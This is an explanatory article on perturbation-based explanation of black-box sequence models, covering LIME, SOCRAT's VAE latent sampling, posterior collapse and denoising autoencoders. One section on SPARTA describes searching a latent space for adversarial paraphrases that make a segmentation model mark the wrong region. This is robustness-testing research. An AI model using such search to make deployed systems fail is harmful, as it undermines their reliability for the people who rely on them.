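# Explaining black-box sequence models by perturbing latent representations

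## Explaining a sequence model through its inputs and outputs

A sequence model is a program that takes a string of units, called tokens, and produces another string. Machine translators and chatbots are sequence models, and so are programs that turn a word's spelling into its pronunciation. A token is usually a word, but it can also be a word piece, a letter or a phoneme. A model is called sequence-to-sequence when its input and output are two separate strings, possibly of different lengths, such as an English sentence and its French translation.

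One way to explain a black-box sequence model is to make many small variations of a single input, run the model on each, and record which output tokens change along with which input tokens. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) introduced a method of this kind, called SOCRAT (short for structured-output causal rationalizer), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*. Unusually, SOCRAT makes the variations with a separate neural network. The network compresses the sentence into a list of numbers, SOCRAT changes those numbers slightly, and the network expands the result into a new sentence.

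MIT News' *How neural networks think*, a plain-language account of SOCRAT, reports that a machine translator turned "The dancer is charming" into "la danseuse est charmante". The English noun has no gender, but French uses "danseur" for a man and "danseuse" for a woman, so something led to the feminine form. An explanation should identify which English words "danseuse" depended on.

Explaining a model through its inputs and outputs requires only black-box access, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the activity of individual neurons or the probabilities from which the model samples. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most outsiders have only black-box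 access. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, point out that a commercial interface rules out gradient methods, which use the weights to calculate how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. For that reason, varying the input has become the main way to explain closed models.

### Explaining a classifier by dropping words

The best-known method of the family is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed for classifiers (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016). A classifier assigns a document to one of a fixed set of categories, usually with a probability. LIME gives a local explanation, which covers one prediction rather than the whole model. The hope is that a model too complicated to summarise overall may still behave simply near one document.

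LIME explores that vicinity by deleting words. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) gives the exact procedure. For a document with *d* distinct words, LIME picks a random number *s* between 1 and *d*, picks *s* of those words at random, and removes every occurrence of them. It repeats this many times to produce a neighbourhood, the set of altered documents on which it queries the black box. Each altered document has a presence vector, with a 1 for each distinct word that remains and a 0 for each word removed.

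LIME then fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box's answers on the neighbourhood. For text the surrogate is a weighted sum of the presence vector, and fitting it means choosing the weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

In this formula, *x* is the original document, *z* is an altered version, *z′* is the presence vector of *z*, and *f(z)* is the probability that the black box returns for *z*. *D* measures the distance between the two documents, and *σ* sets how quickly a version's influence fades with distance, so a version with most of its words missing has little influence. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result readable. Those weights are the explanation, and a large positive weight marks a word whose presence pushed the prediction towards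 the category.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The accuracy score alone would not have revealed that the classifier relied on such words. They also tested faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does, on classifiers that used at most ten known words per document. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is a good result, but the test favored LIME because its explanations consist of the presence of words, which was also the classifiers' only input.

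The original paper called the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes LIME as still popular "despite documented instability across repeated runs".

### What sentences add

LIME needs the black box to return one number per query, and when there are several categories, it explains each separately. A translator has no fixed list of categories, and its output consists of parts. Jaakkola asked MIT News "what does it mean to give an explanation?" when the prediction is itself a sentence. One could treat the whole sentence "la danseuse est charmante" as a category and check whether the translator still produced it, but then a switch from "est" to "était" would count as much as a switch from "danseuse" to "danseur", and the yes-or-no result wouldn't show whether the gender had changed.

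The difficulty has persisted since 2017. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) describes methods that score input features as limited to closed-ended tasks with standard formats or known right answers. That is too strong, because gSMILE already extends LIME to generated text, but this extension has its own problems. According to Picov and Goru, the closed model must write a new answer for each altered prompt, which is expensive, and a small change to the prompt can greatly change the answer. They instead keep the original answer fixed and measure how its probability under a smaller open model changes as parts of the prompt are removed. Each query then yields a single number, so LIME's regression works again.

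The scores apply to the answer as a whole, so they cannot separate the causes of "danseuse" from the causes of "est". They also describe the smaller model, which may respond to the prompt differently from the closed one. Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words by hand for each of 50 questions. On these questions, their method scored 0.563 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance, and gSMILE scored 0.431. They call the absolute performance modest, which seems right.

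The other difficulty is that deleting words can leave unnatural sentences. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give the example of "The movie was bad", which random deletion can reduce to "movie bad". A classifier trained on natural text has seen few such fragments, so its outputs for them are unreliable. This matters little if the classifier only counts words, but a translator depends on word order and grammar. Deleting "dancer" from the running example leaves "The is charming", and the French output then reflects how the translator handles a broken sentence as much as any role "dancer" played in the original.

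*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that deleting individual tokens severely corrupts syntax in open-ended generation, and avoids this by using whole sentences as the units. That helps with a long prompt but not at all when the input is a single sentence to translate. The explainer needs alternatives that are still ordinary English, stay close to the original, and differ from it in only a few words. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, describes choosing such nearby texts as a major complication of LIME.

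### SOCRAT's pipeline

SOCRAT gets its alternatives from a variational autoencoder, a neural network with two parts. The encoder turns a sentence into a fixed-length vector of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the sentence from that code. The two are trained together to reproduce the original sentence. Because the code is compact, the network must exploit regularities in the language, such as which words tend to occur together. In a variational autoencoder, training also constrains how the codes are spread out.

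Latent perturbation means changing a latent code and decoding the result. With a well-trained autoencoder, this tends to produce sentences rather than fragments. MIT News illustrates this with the sentence "She gasped in surprise". The network gives fairly high probability to "She squealed in surprise" and "She gasped in horror", and much less to "She swam in surprise" or "She gasped in coffee". The autoencoder is the explainer's tool and plays no part in the translation, and the explainer can train it without knowing anything about the black box.

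The pipeline then perturbs the input, queries the black box, estimates the dependence between tokens, groups the tokens, and ranks the groups. Suppose the autoencoder proposed four variations of the running example. The first row below is the real translation, and the other four are invented to show the reasoning.

| English input | The / dancer / is / charming | French output |
|---|---|---|
| The dancer is charming | 1 1 1 1 | la danseuse est charmante |
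| The dancer is famous | 1 1 1 0 | le danseur est célèbre |
| The singer is charming | 1 0 1 1 | la chanteuse est charmante |
| The dancer was charming | 1 1 0 1 | la danseuse était charmante |
| This dancer is charming | 0 1 1 1 | cette danseuse est charmante |

The middle column is again the presence vector, but a 0 now means that another word has replaced the original. In the French column, "danseuse" disappears when "dancer" is replaced, as expected, but also when "charming" is replaced. It remains when "The" or "is" is replaced. The word "est" disappears only when "is" is replaced.

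SOCRAT does this reading statistically, over many more sentences. For each pair of an original input token and an original output token, it fits a dependence coefficient, a weight that links the presence of the input token to the appearance of the output token. Four English words and four French words give sixteen coefficients. The method handles a multi-token output by modeling separately whether each token of the original translation appears, so "chanteuse" in the third row matters only because "danseuse" is missing.

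Sixteen coefficients are manageable, but two sentences of thirty words would give nine hundred. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore treat the tokens as points in a graph, use the coefficients as the strengths of the lines between them, and divide the graph into groups of strongly connected tokens. In the invented data the division is easy. "Is" and "est" form one group. "The", "dancer" and "charming" form another with "la", "danseuse" and "charmante", since the French article and adjective take their gender from the noun. Real coefficients are rarely so clean, and dividing the graph becomes an optimisation problem. Finally, they select the most relevant groups to display.

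The method produces a short list of explanation groups, each containing input tokens and the output tokens that depend on them. MIT News reports that in the real analysis of this sentence, "charming" influenced the choice of "danseuse" as heavily as "dancer" did, so a different adjective might have produced a different noun. The article attributes this to gender bias in the translator's training texts. That interpretation is plausible, but a person has to supply it, because the group contains only the words and the strength of their connection.

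### What "causal" means here

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the tokens in a group causally related, but only in a narrow sense. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) states the convention that an algorithm's inputs are causes of its output, which implies nothing about causes outside the computer. For example, the presence of the word "Posting" caused the newsgroup classifier to predict "Atheism", even though the word does not make anybody an atheist.

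The evidence for such a claim comes from intervening on the input, in this case by replacing "charming" and observing the effect on the translation. "Charming" and "danseuse" might often occur together in a large collection of French and English texts, but that association would exist whether or not the translator used it. *Null importance* (2026) similarly defines the causal relevance of an input feature as the largest difference in the output distribution that switching the feature between two values can produce. SOCRAT tries only the values that its altered sentences contain, and it often changes several words at once, which makes the individual coefficients harder to interpret causally.

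A local explanation also differs from a word alignment, a much older tool in machine translation, because it relies on intervention. An alignment model learns which words correspond from a large collection of translated sentence pairs. It would connect "dancer" with "danseur" and "danseuse", and "charming" with "charmant" and "charmante". It would probably not connect "charming" with "danseuse", because neither is a translation of the other. The alignment model describes the correspondence between two languages, so it doesn't need to query the translator. SOCRAT explains one output of one system, and a dependence it finds there may be absent from the next sentence. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly note that features that matter globally to a classifier may not matter locally, and vice versa.

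A third approach is to look inside the model. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) separates methods that examine neurons and layers to learn how a network arrived at a prediction from methods that identify the input elements behind it to learn why. Attention falls between the two and fits neither neatly. For each word they produce, many translation models compute a set of attention weights over the positions of the source sentence. The weights add up to one and determine how much each position's internal vector contributes. Arranged in a grid of French words against English words, they look much like SOCRAT's coefficients, and the model already computes them when it translates.

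Attention weights, however, apply to internal vectors, and the vector at the position of "dancer" may already carry information from "charming" a few words later. A high weight there would not show which of the two English words produced the feminine noun. Reading attention weights also requires at least grey-box access. SOCRAT requires only input and output sentences, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could apply it to two machine translators and a human one in the same experiments.

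## Generating altered sentences by perturbing a latent code

A variational autoencoder encodes a sentence as a probability distribution over latent codes. For an input sentence *x*, SOCRAT's encoder outputs a mean *μ* and a spread *σ*, two lists of numbers that define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In the network that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained for their experiments on sentences, each list has 400 entries, one for each dimension of the code. Codes drawn at random from this distribution can decode to different sentences.

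The procedure has five steps:

1. Encode *x* to obtain *μ* and *σ*.
2. Draw *N* codes from a Gaussian with mean *μ*, after scaling its variance by a number *α*: $\tilde z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \mathrm{diag}(\alpha\sigma))$.
3. Decode each code $\tilde z_i$ into an altered sentence $\tilde x_i$.
4. Submit each altered sentence to the black box and record its output $\tilde y_i$.
5. Add the original input and output to the *N* new pairs.

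The "diag" in the formula means that the noise in each dimension is independent of the noise in the others. Including the original pair guarantees that every original token in the input and output occurs at least once in the data. The black box is not used until the fourth step, so an explainer can inspect the altered sentences and discard a bad batch before querying it.

### How α sets the amount of change

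Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call *α* a sampling temperature. A larger *α* makes the altered sentences more diverse but risks losing the original meaning. Their supplement lists fifteen altered versions of each of two sentences in order of increasing *α*, but doesn't give the values of *α*. The table below shows three altered versions of "Students said they looked forward to his class" and how many of the nine original tokens, including the full stop, each one keeps.

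| Altered sentence | Original tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Students said they looked forward to his history . | 8 |
| Students said they can go to that class . | 6 |
| What having they : visit to his language ? | 3 |

SOCRAT needs versions like the one with "history", because any change in the translation must come from the one replaced word. "Students said they can go to that class" is still grammatical, but it loses "looked", "forward" and "his" all at once, and its meaning has changed. The version that begins "What having they" is not a sentence.

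The list is only roughly ordered by how much each sentence changes. Among the versions of the other sentence, "The part you play in making the news is very important", the ninth only replaces "part" with "key", while the second, made with a lower *α*, is "The question you play in making the funding is a important". This can happen because *α* controls only the typical size of the noise. The direction is random, and a large step in one direction may change the sentence less than a small step in another. The error "a important" also shows that a low *α* doesn't guarantee grammatical English.

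If *α* is too small, most samples decode to the original sentence. Codes are continuous but sentences are discrete, so a whole region of codes must decode to the same text. Training a variational autoencoder also teaches the decoder to rebuild the original sentence from codes with unscaled noise (*α* = 1). The better the decoder has learned this, the fewer alternatives it produces at that setting. Suppose 90 of 100 samples decode to "The dancer is charming". Only the other ten are informative, and if none of them replaces "charming", it is impossible to tell from the samples whether "danseuse" depended on that word.

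If *α* is too large, many words disappear at once. The sample "What having they : visit to his language ?" is missing six of the nine original tokens, and its translation will probably share little with the original translation. Any of the six could be responsible for any of the missing output tokens. The sample is also outside the neighbourhood that a local explanation is supposed to cover.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe no counterpart to LIME's distance weighting, so *α* alone determines how local the explanation is. They sample at several scales to ensure diversity. They also note that the quality of the estimates depends on how often each token occurs in the altered sentences. This suggests choosing *α* by decoding a batch, counting how often each original token survives, and adjusting *α* until every token appears in some of the altered sentences but not all.

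### Why the samples form a shell

One might expect samples from a Gaussian to include many close to its centre, since the density is highest there. With 400 dimensions this almost never happens. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the noise after scaling, and assume for now that it is the same in every dimension. The squared distance from the mean is the sum of 400 squared noise terms *ε*, each of which averages *s*²:

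$$\|\tilde z-\mu\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^{400}\varepsilon_j^2\approx 400\,s^2, \qquad \|\tilde z-\mu\|\approx 20\,s.$$

A sample's distance from the mean barely varies, because unusually large and small terms tend to cancel. The standard deviation of the distance is about 0.7*s*, so roughly 95% of samples lie between 18.6*s* and 21.4*s* from the mean. The chance that a sample falls within 10*s* of the mean is less than one in 10⁵⁰.

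In a blog post on high-dimensional Gaussians, Cook explains that the probability of landing at a given distance from the centre depends on the density there multiplied by the available volume. The density falls with distance, but the volume grows very quickly. In 100 dimensions, 63.4% of a ball's volume lies in the outermost hundredth of its radius, and in 400 dimensions, 98% does.

*On Latent Distributions Without Finite Mean in Generative Models* (2018) compares the resulting shape to a soap bubble when explaining why a straight line between two codes drawn from a generative model's overall latent distribution passes through improbable regions. SOCRAT's bubble is smaller and surrounds the code of a single sentence.

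Changing *α* therefore changes the radius of the whole shell. The distance is proportional to the square root of the variance, so doubling the distance takes four times the variance. A single value of *α* gives samples that are all at almost the same distance, so a neighbourhood with both near and far codes requires several values. Anyone reimplementing the method also needs to know whether *α* multiplies the variance or the standard deviation. The supplement describes it as scaling the variance, but *σ* usually denotes a standard deviation. If a program multiplies the standard deviation by *α* instead, doubling *α* doubles the distance, so a value that works well under one convention could work badly under the other.

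The samples are also far from each other. According to the course notes *Gaussian Annulus Theorem*, the squared distance between two samples with unit noise is about twice the number of dimensions, which here gives a distance of about 28*s*. Each altered code is closer to the original than to any other altered code, and the samples lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the original. A hundred samples cover only a small share of the possible directions, so two runs with different random numbers may explore different alternatives. This is one reason the explanation can change between runs.

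In practice *σ* differs between dimensions, which can make the shell thicker. If ten dimensions carried nearly all the noise, the distance would vary by about 22% of its average, compared with 3.5% when all 400 contribute equally.

### Decoding, duplicates and queries

The decoder can also add randomness. It writes a sentence one word at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next word. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, so each code yields one sentence and all the variation comes from the latent noise. Random decoding draws each word according to its probability, so one code can yield several sentences even without latent noise.

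Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not specify whether they used random or greedy decoding. MIT News attributes the alternatives to the decoder's word probabilities, which fits random decoding, but the published algorithm adds the randomness to the latent code. Under random decoding, a small *α* no longer ensures a small change, because one unlikely word early in the sentence can change the rest. Greedy decoding makes *α* easier to interpret but produces more duplicates.

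The published algorithm does not remove duplicate sentences. If the black box always gives the same answer to the same sentence, a program can store that answer and reuse it. The copies can still be either kept in the regression or dropped. Keeping them gives more weight to the sentences that the decoder produces most often, which will tend to be close to the original. It also makes the estimates look too certain, because the regression treats each copy as a separate observation.

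Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used 100 altered sentences per explanation when they compared translators, and 50 for a dialogue system and for a translator they had deliberately biased. Longer inputs require more queries because each additional input token adds a coefficient to every regression. Output length does not by itself increase the number of queries needed, since the regressions for all the output tokens share the same data. The total can also be misleading, because if only five of 100 samples replace "charming", the estimate of its influence depends mainly on those five.

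Translating a hundred short sentences costs little on a commercial service, such as the Microsoft service used in these experiments. Long prompts require much more text. With a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, explaining one chatbot answer with a hundred queries would involve 250,000 tokens. The study also used a native German speaker as a black box, which took the most work because the speaker had to translate the altered sentences too, going word for word when a sentence could not be translated directly.

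Chatbots raise a further difficulty because many choose words at random and give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a translator worked this way and produced "danseuse" in 80% of its translations of the unchanged sentence. The word would then be missing from about a fifth of the outputs even when nothing relevant had changed. With few samples, the regression might wrongly attribute this to whichever input word happened to be absent. Repeating the original query ten or twenty times gives an estimate of how often the word disappears by chance. If an output token often disappears without any change to the input, its appearance in the original answer was partly due to chance, and no group of input words fully explains it.

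Some interfaces let the user turn off random sampling. This removes most of the variation, but the explanation then concerns the model's most probable answer, which may not be the one the user wanted explained. If sampling can't be turned off, extra queries are probably better used on new altered sentences than on many repeats of each one, because both average out the noise but new sentences also vary the words.

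A black box can also carry information from one query to the next. The German speaker translated all the sentences in one go and could remember earlier ones, while the two automatic systems started afresh each time. The dependence coefficients were higher overall for the human, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that this context may be the reason. If they are right, the higher coefficients partly reflect how they collected the translations. The same could happen if someone sent a chatbot a hundred altered prompts in one conversation, so each prompt should go in a new conversation.

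### SPARTA: searching around a code for harmful paraphrases

Researchers still sample from a Gaussian around a sentence's code, now with much larger autoencoders. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) uses the technique to test the robustness of reasoning segmentation models. Such a model takes an image and a question, such as what a girl in the picture might be using to eat her dessert, and marks the relevant part of the image. SPARTA searches for paraphrases of the question that make the model mark the wrong part.

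SPARTA uses SONAR, a multilingual autoencoder with a billion parameters and 768-dimensional codes. Unlike SOCRAT's encoder, SONAR's gives a single code with no spread, so SPARTA must supply the spread. It draws 32 codes around the question's code and decodes them with beam search, a non-random procedure that keeps the five most promising partial sentences at each step. It submits each paraphrase along with the image. Reinforcement learning adjusts the mean and the spread to favour codes whose paraphrases reduced the overlap between the marked region and the correct one, while a penalty keeps the mean near the original code. A hundred rounds take 3,200 queries for one question.

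On the LLMSeg-40k dataset, SPARTA cut the overlap by at least 5% in 48.7% of cases for the smaller version of LISA, a widely used segmentation model, compared with 30.9% for the best competing method. These rates rely on an automatic check that each sentence is a paraphrase. When Zinkovich and colleagues compared the check with human labels on 310 pairs, about a third of the sentences it accepted were not valid paraphrases, so the true success rates are probably lower for all the methods. SPARTA's samples would also make a poor neighbourhood for SOCRAT, because SPARTA searches for sentences on which the model fails.

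Zinkovich and colleagues also found that one of SONAR's 768 dimensions correlates strongly with sentence length (−0.956). Noise in that dimension would probably lengthen or shorten the decoded sentence, while the same amount of noise in another might replace a word or change nothing. Two codes on the same shell can therefore decode to sentences that differ from the original by very different amounts, depending on how training has arranged the latent space.

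## How reconstruction and regularisation shape the perturbations

Training a variational autoencoder (VAE) balances accurate reconstruction against keeping the codes close to a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. For each sentence *x*, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\bigr).$$

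Here *q(z|x)* is the Gaussian that the encoder outputs for *x*, and *p(x|z)* is the probability that the decoder gives to the original sentence when it starts from the code *z*. The first term is high when noisy codes still decode to *x*. The second, the KL term, measures how far the sentence's Gaussian lies from the prior, and *β* sets its weight. A standard VAE uses *β* = 1. For Gaussian codes the KL term is a sum over the dimensions of the code:

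$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\bigl(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\bigr).$$

A dimension with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 adds nothing to the penalty. Moving the mean to 3 adds 4.5. Reducing the spread to 0.1 adds about 1.8, and the penalty grows without limit as the spread approaches zero. The penalty therefore keeps some noise in the code. SOCRAT depends on this noise because *α* multiplies the encoder's spread, so if the spread were zero, no value of *α* would produce any variation.

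The penalty also limits how much of the code the decoder can use. The penalty and the reconstruction loss are both in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms, so they can be compared. If a decoder without any code had a reconstruction loss of 80 nats on a twenty-word sentence, or 4 per word, a code could reduce that loss by at most 80 nats. A dimension with a spread of 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats to the penalty on average, if the means vary enough between sentences for the codes as a whole to match the prior. At *β* = 1, using more than about 35 of SOCRAT's 400 dimensions this way would add more to the penalty than it could remove from the reconstruction loss. The other 365 would keep a spread near 1 and have almost no effect on the text.

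In the example, the 35 useful dimensions contribute 0.35 to the average squared distance from the mean, while the idle ones contribute 365. Nearly all of the distance between the original code and the shell of samples around it therefore comes from noise that has no effect on the decoded sentence. Comparing the sentences is a safer way to judge whether a sample is local than comparing the codes.

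### When the penalty is too weak or too strong

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that their method would probably fail with an ordinary autoencoder, because a small change in the code could cause a large change in the sentence. An ordinary autoencoder is trained only to rebuild each sentence from its exact code, so training doesn't constrain what the codes in between decode to. A code close to that of "The dancer is charming" could decode to a sentence about trade policy.

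Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020) did not test this, but they measured something close to it in *Educating Text Autoencoders*. They trained several kinds of autoencoder on 444,000 short sentences from Yelp reviews, including an adversarial autoencoder (AAE), which gives each sentence a single code with no spread. A second network, the discriminator, replaces the KL term. It learns to distinguish the codes of real sentences from random draws from the prior, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. This constrains the overall distribution of the codes but not where any particular sentence falls within it.

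The AAE rebuilt its inputs almost perfectly, but sentences with nearby codes had little in common. The sentences with codes nearest to "my waitress katie was fantastic, attentive and personable" included "the crab po boy was also bland and forgettable". Shen and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the encoder is flexible enough, and the decoder's log-probabilities change only gradually with the code, the best achievable reconstruction is the same however a fixed set of codes is assigned to the training sentences, one to each. Swapping the codes of the waitress and crab sentences would not make reconstruction worse, so training does not favour placing similar sentences together.

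Too strong a penalty causes the opposite failure, posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs roughly the prior for every sentence and the decoder ignores the code. The decoder can do this because it also receives the words it has already generated, and a good language model can predict much of a sentence from those alone. At *β* = 1, each nat of information in the code adds at least one nat to the penalty and reduces the reconstruction loss by at most one nat, so a decoder powerful enough to do without the code gains nothing by using it. Early in training the code is also mostly noise, so ignoring it is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

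Shen and colleagues found complete collapse in their standard VAE. Its reconstructions scored close to 0 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that reaches 1 for identical texts. Hiding some of the previous words from the decoder, an older remedy intended to make it rely on the code, raised the score to at most 0.128. Lowering the KL weight worked much better, and they settled on *β* = 0.15. This setting is sensitive, however, and *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Narasimhan, Dey and Desarkar, 2022) also reports that such models needed careful tuning to avoid collapse.

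With a collapsed autoencoder, SOCRAT would still produce fluent sentences, but they would be unrelated to the input, so checking only for grammatical English would not reveal the problem. Lowering *α* would not help, because even the mean of the code would no longer identify the input sentence. The presence vectors would be mostly zeros, with ones only where common words such as "the" happened to match.

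### SOCRAT's training schedule

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call training VAEs for text notoriously hard, so they introduce the difficulties gradually. The encoder and decoder each have three layers of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read or write one word at a time while updating a running memory of 500 numbers. The code between them has 400 dimensions. The VAE trains for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 10 million English sentences from a public translation dataset.

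| Epoch | Change in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | No noise and no KL term; the decoder works directly from the mean |
| 2 | Noise begins to rise gradually towards its full strength |
| 8 | The weight of the KL term begins to rise |

Gradually raising a quantity in this way is called annealing. In the first epoch the network is an ordinary autoencoder, so the decoder learns to depend on the code while the code is still reliable. The noise then forces the decoder to rebuild the same sentence from a small region instead of a single point. Until the eighth epoch, the encoder can counteract the noise by shrinking the spread or moving the means further apart, since the loss penalises neither. The KL term then pulls the codes back together. Because the decoder has already used the code for seven epochs, collapse is less likely than if the penalty had applied from the start.

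Annealing the KL weight was an established technique. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added a gradual increase in noise, which they found made training much more stable. They stopped raising the KL weight if perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts held-out sentences, worsened by more than a set threshold, so the final weight may be well below 1. The supplement gives neither the final weight nor the threshold, which makes the balance between reconstruction and regularisation hard to reproduce.

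The published samples show that this autoencoder did not collapse. The word "class" remains in seven of the fifteen altered versions of "Students said they looked forward to his class", and "forward" remains in six. But even the least altered version of the other example sentence, "The part you play in making the news is very important", loses two words and becomes "The part with play in making the news is important". It is unclear whether noise or poor reconstruction caused this, because the list does not include a decoding of the mean without noise.

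### How reconstruction errors reach the explanation

Small error rates add up over a sentence. If the decoder restores each token independently with probability 0.95, it reconstructs a 20-token sentence exactly with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36% of the time. At 0.99 the figure is 82%. Real errors are not independent, since one wrong word can cause more errors later in the sentence, and they tend to fall on rare words, which the network saw less often in training.

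Decoder errors that happen every time are more serious than occasional random ones, which do little harm. SOCRAT queries the black box with the sentence the decoder actually produced and computes the presence vector from the same sentence, so a word lost by accident is just one more perturbation.

If the decoder has never learned to write "Ljubljana", it might replace the word with "London" or "Lisbon" in all 100 altered versions of the invented sentence "The dancer from Ljubljana is charming". "Ljubljana" would then appear in the regression data only in the original pair, which SOCRAT always includes. A word contributes to the fit only through the rows where it appears, so only one of the 101 rows would bear on the coefficients for "Ljubljana".

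That row, the original pair, also contains every word of the original translation, so it can only raise the coefficients of "Ljubljana", whichever French word is being explained. The rest of each coefficient's value comes from the regression's prior, a default chosen before seeing any data, which SOCRAT sets above zero. "Ljubljana" will therefore seem to have some influence on every French word, by an amount that depends mostly on this default. SOCRAT also estimates the uncertainty of each coefficient, which should be large here and gives some warning.

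A consistent error can also move the whole neighbourhood. If the decoder always turned "dancer" into "singer", the samples would surround "The singer is charming", and the analysis would show how the translator produces "chanteuse", not how it produces "danseuse".

Both problems take little computation to detect before any query to the black box. Decoding the mean without noise shows which words the autoencoder cannot restore, and the counts of surviving words used to help choose *α* also show which words are almost never present. The explainer can then put the missing word back into some of the altered sentences by hand, for example by replacing "London" with "Ljubljana", so that the regression data include it in more than one context.

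### Reconstruction, locality and denoising

In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) turn these concerns into two requirements for an autoencoder that generates neighbourhoods. It must reconstruct texts well, so that the samples surround the text being explained, and it must preserve locality, which they define as mapping similar texts to nearby codes. An AAE can reconstruct well but fail to preserve locality, and a collapsed VAE meets neither requirement. Cai and colleagues argue that the KL term makes a VAE sacrifice reconstruction. They choose instead the denoising adversarial autoencoder (DAAE), which Shen and colleagues designed to repair the AAE's disordered codes.

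The DAAE damages each training sentence by deleting every word with some probability, 0.3 in the main experiments. It encodes the damaged copy but must rebuild the original:

$$\min_{E,G}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_G(x\mid E(x_{\mathrm{del}}))\bigr]-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}.$$

*E* is the encoder, *G* the decoder, *D* the discriminator and *x*<sub>del</sub> the damaged copy. The adversarial loss, weighted by *λ*, is the discriminator's error in distinguishing codes from samples drawn from the prior. The encoder is trained to increase this error and the discriminator to reduce it. Without the deletions, this is the AAE objective.

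The deletions favour locality because similar sentences can produce the same damaged copy. Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of "The food was good" and "The food was superb", which both become "The food was" when the last word is deleted. With a deletion rate of 0.3, this happens to each sentence about 10% of the time. The encoder gives identical inputs identical codes, so the decoder has to assign reasonable probability to both originals from the code of "The food was". Because the decoder's probabilities change only gradually with the code, the easiest solution is to place both sentences close to the shared fragment. Four-word sentences that differ in two words are each reduced to their shared fragment only about 4% of the time, so there is less pressure to place them close together.

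To show the effect, Shen and colleagues made an artificial dataset with five clusters. They drew five random strings of 50 zeros and ones and made 100 variants of each string by flipping each digit with probability 0.2. Two variants of the same string differ in 16 places on average, while variants of different strings differ in about 25. The researchers then trained an AAE and a DAAE with two-dimensional codes, which can be plotted directly.

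The AAE met both parts of its objective. It rebuilt every string perfectly, and its codes matched the prior so well that the discriminator could do no better than chance. But the plot showed the five groups mixed together. The DAAE also rebuilt undamaged strings perfectly, but it kept the groups apart. The test favoured the DAAE, because the damage used in its training was the same random flipping that had created the groups. But flipping rates of 0.1 and 0.3 gave similar results, so the outcome does not depend on an exact match.

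On real reviews the improvement was smaller but clear. For each sentence, Shen and colleagues found the ten others that needed the fewest word edits to match it and checked how many were also near it in the latent space. The DAAE placed about 1.5 to 2 times as many of them nearby as the AAE did. At every level of reconstruction accuracy, it also generated more fluent sentences than the other autoencoders, including VAEs with reduced KL weights.

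This kind of locality is based on shared words, so it can place sentences with opposite meanings side by side. Narasimhan and colleagues searched a DAAE's latent space for the nearest neighbours of "the man said the pasta is spicy", where "spicy" counted as a complaint, and the closest was the same sentence with "good" in place of "spicy". They regard this as a defect and propose adding noise to the numerical representation of each word, which encourages sentences of the same sentiment to cluster. That makes sense for changing the style of a text, but the DAAE's behaviour is arguably better for SOCRAT. Changing a single word shows how that word affects the model's output, and a replacement with the opposite meaning is often the most informative.

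### Changing the autoencoder changes the explanation

Cai and colleagues also tested whether these properties affect explanations. Their explainer, XPROA, works on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. It finds reviews with the opposite label, generates texts between their codes and the code of the review being explained, and fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs. They varied only the autoencoder, comparing a DAAE with a VAE with the same network structure at four code sizes.

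To measure the quality of an explanation, they masked the words marked as supporting the prediction, reinforced those marked as opposing it, and recorded how far the classifier's confidence fell. A larger drop means that the explanation found words that matter to the classifier. The table gives the results for a classifier of Amazon reviews, along with the reconstruction loss on test data (lower is better).

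| Code size | DAAE: reconstruction loss | DAAE: confidence drop | VAE: reconstruction loss | VAE: confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.77 | 0.464 | 25.23 | 0.329 |
| 64 | 5.47 | 0.528 | 25.72 | 0.268 |
| 96 | 4.18 | 0.557 | 27.00 | 0.296 |
| 128 | 3.93 | 0.567 | 27.75 | 0.332 |

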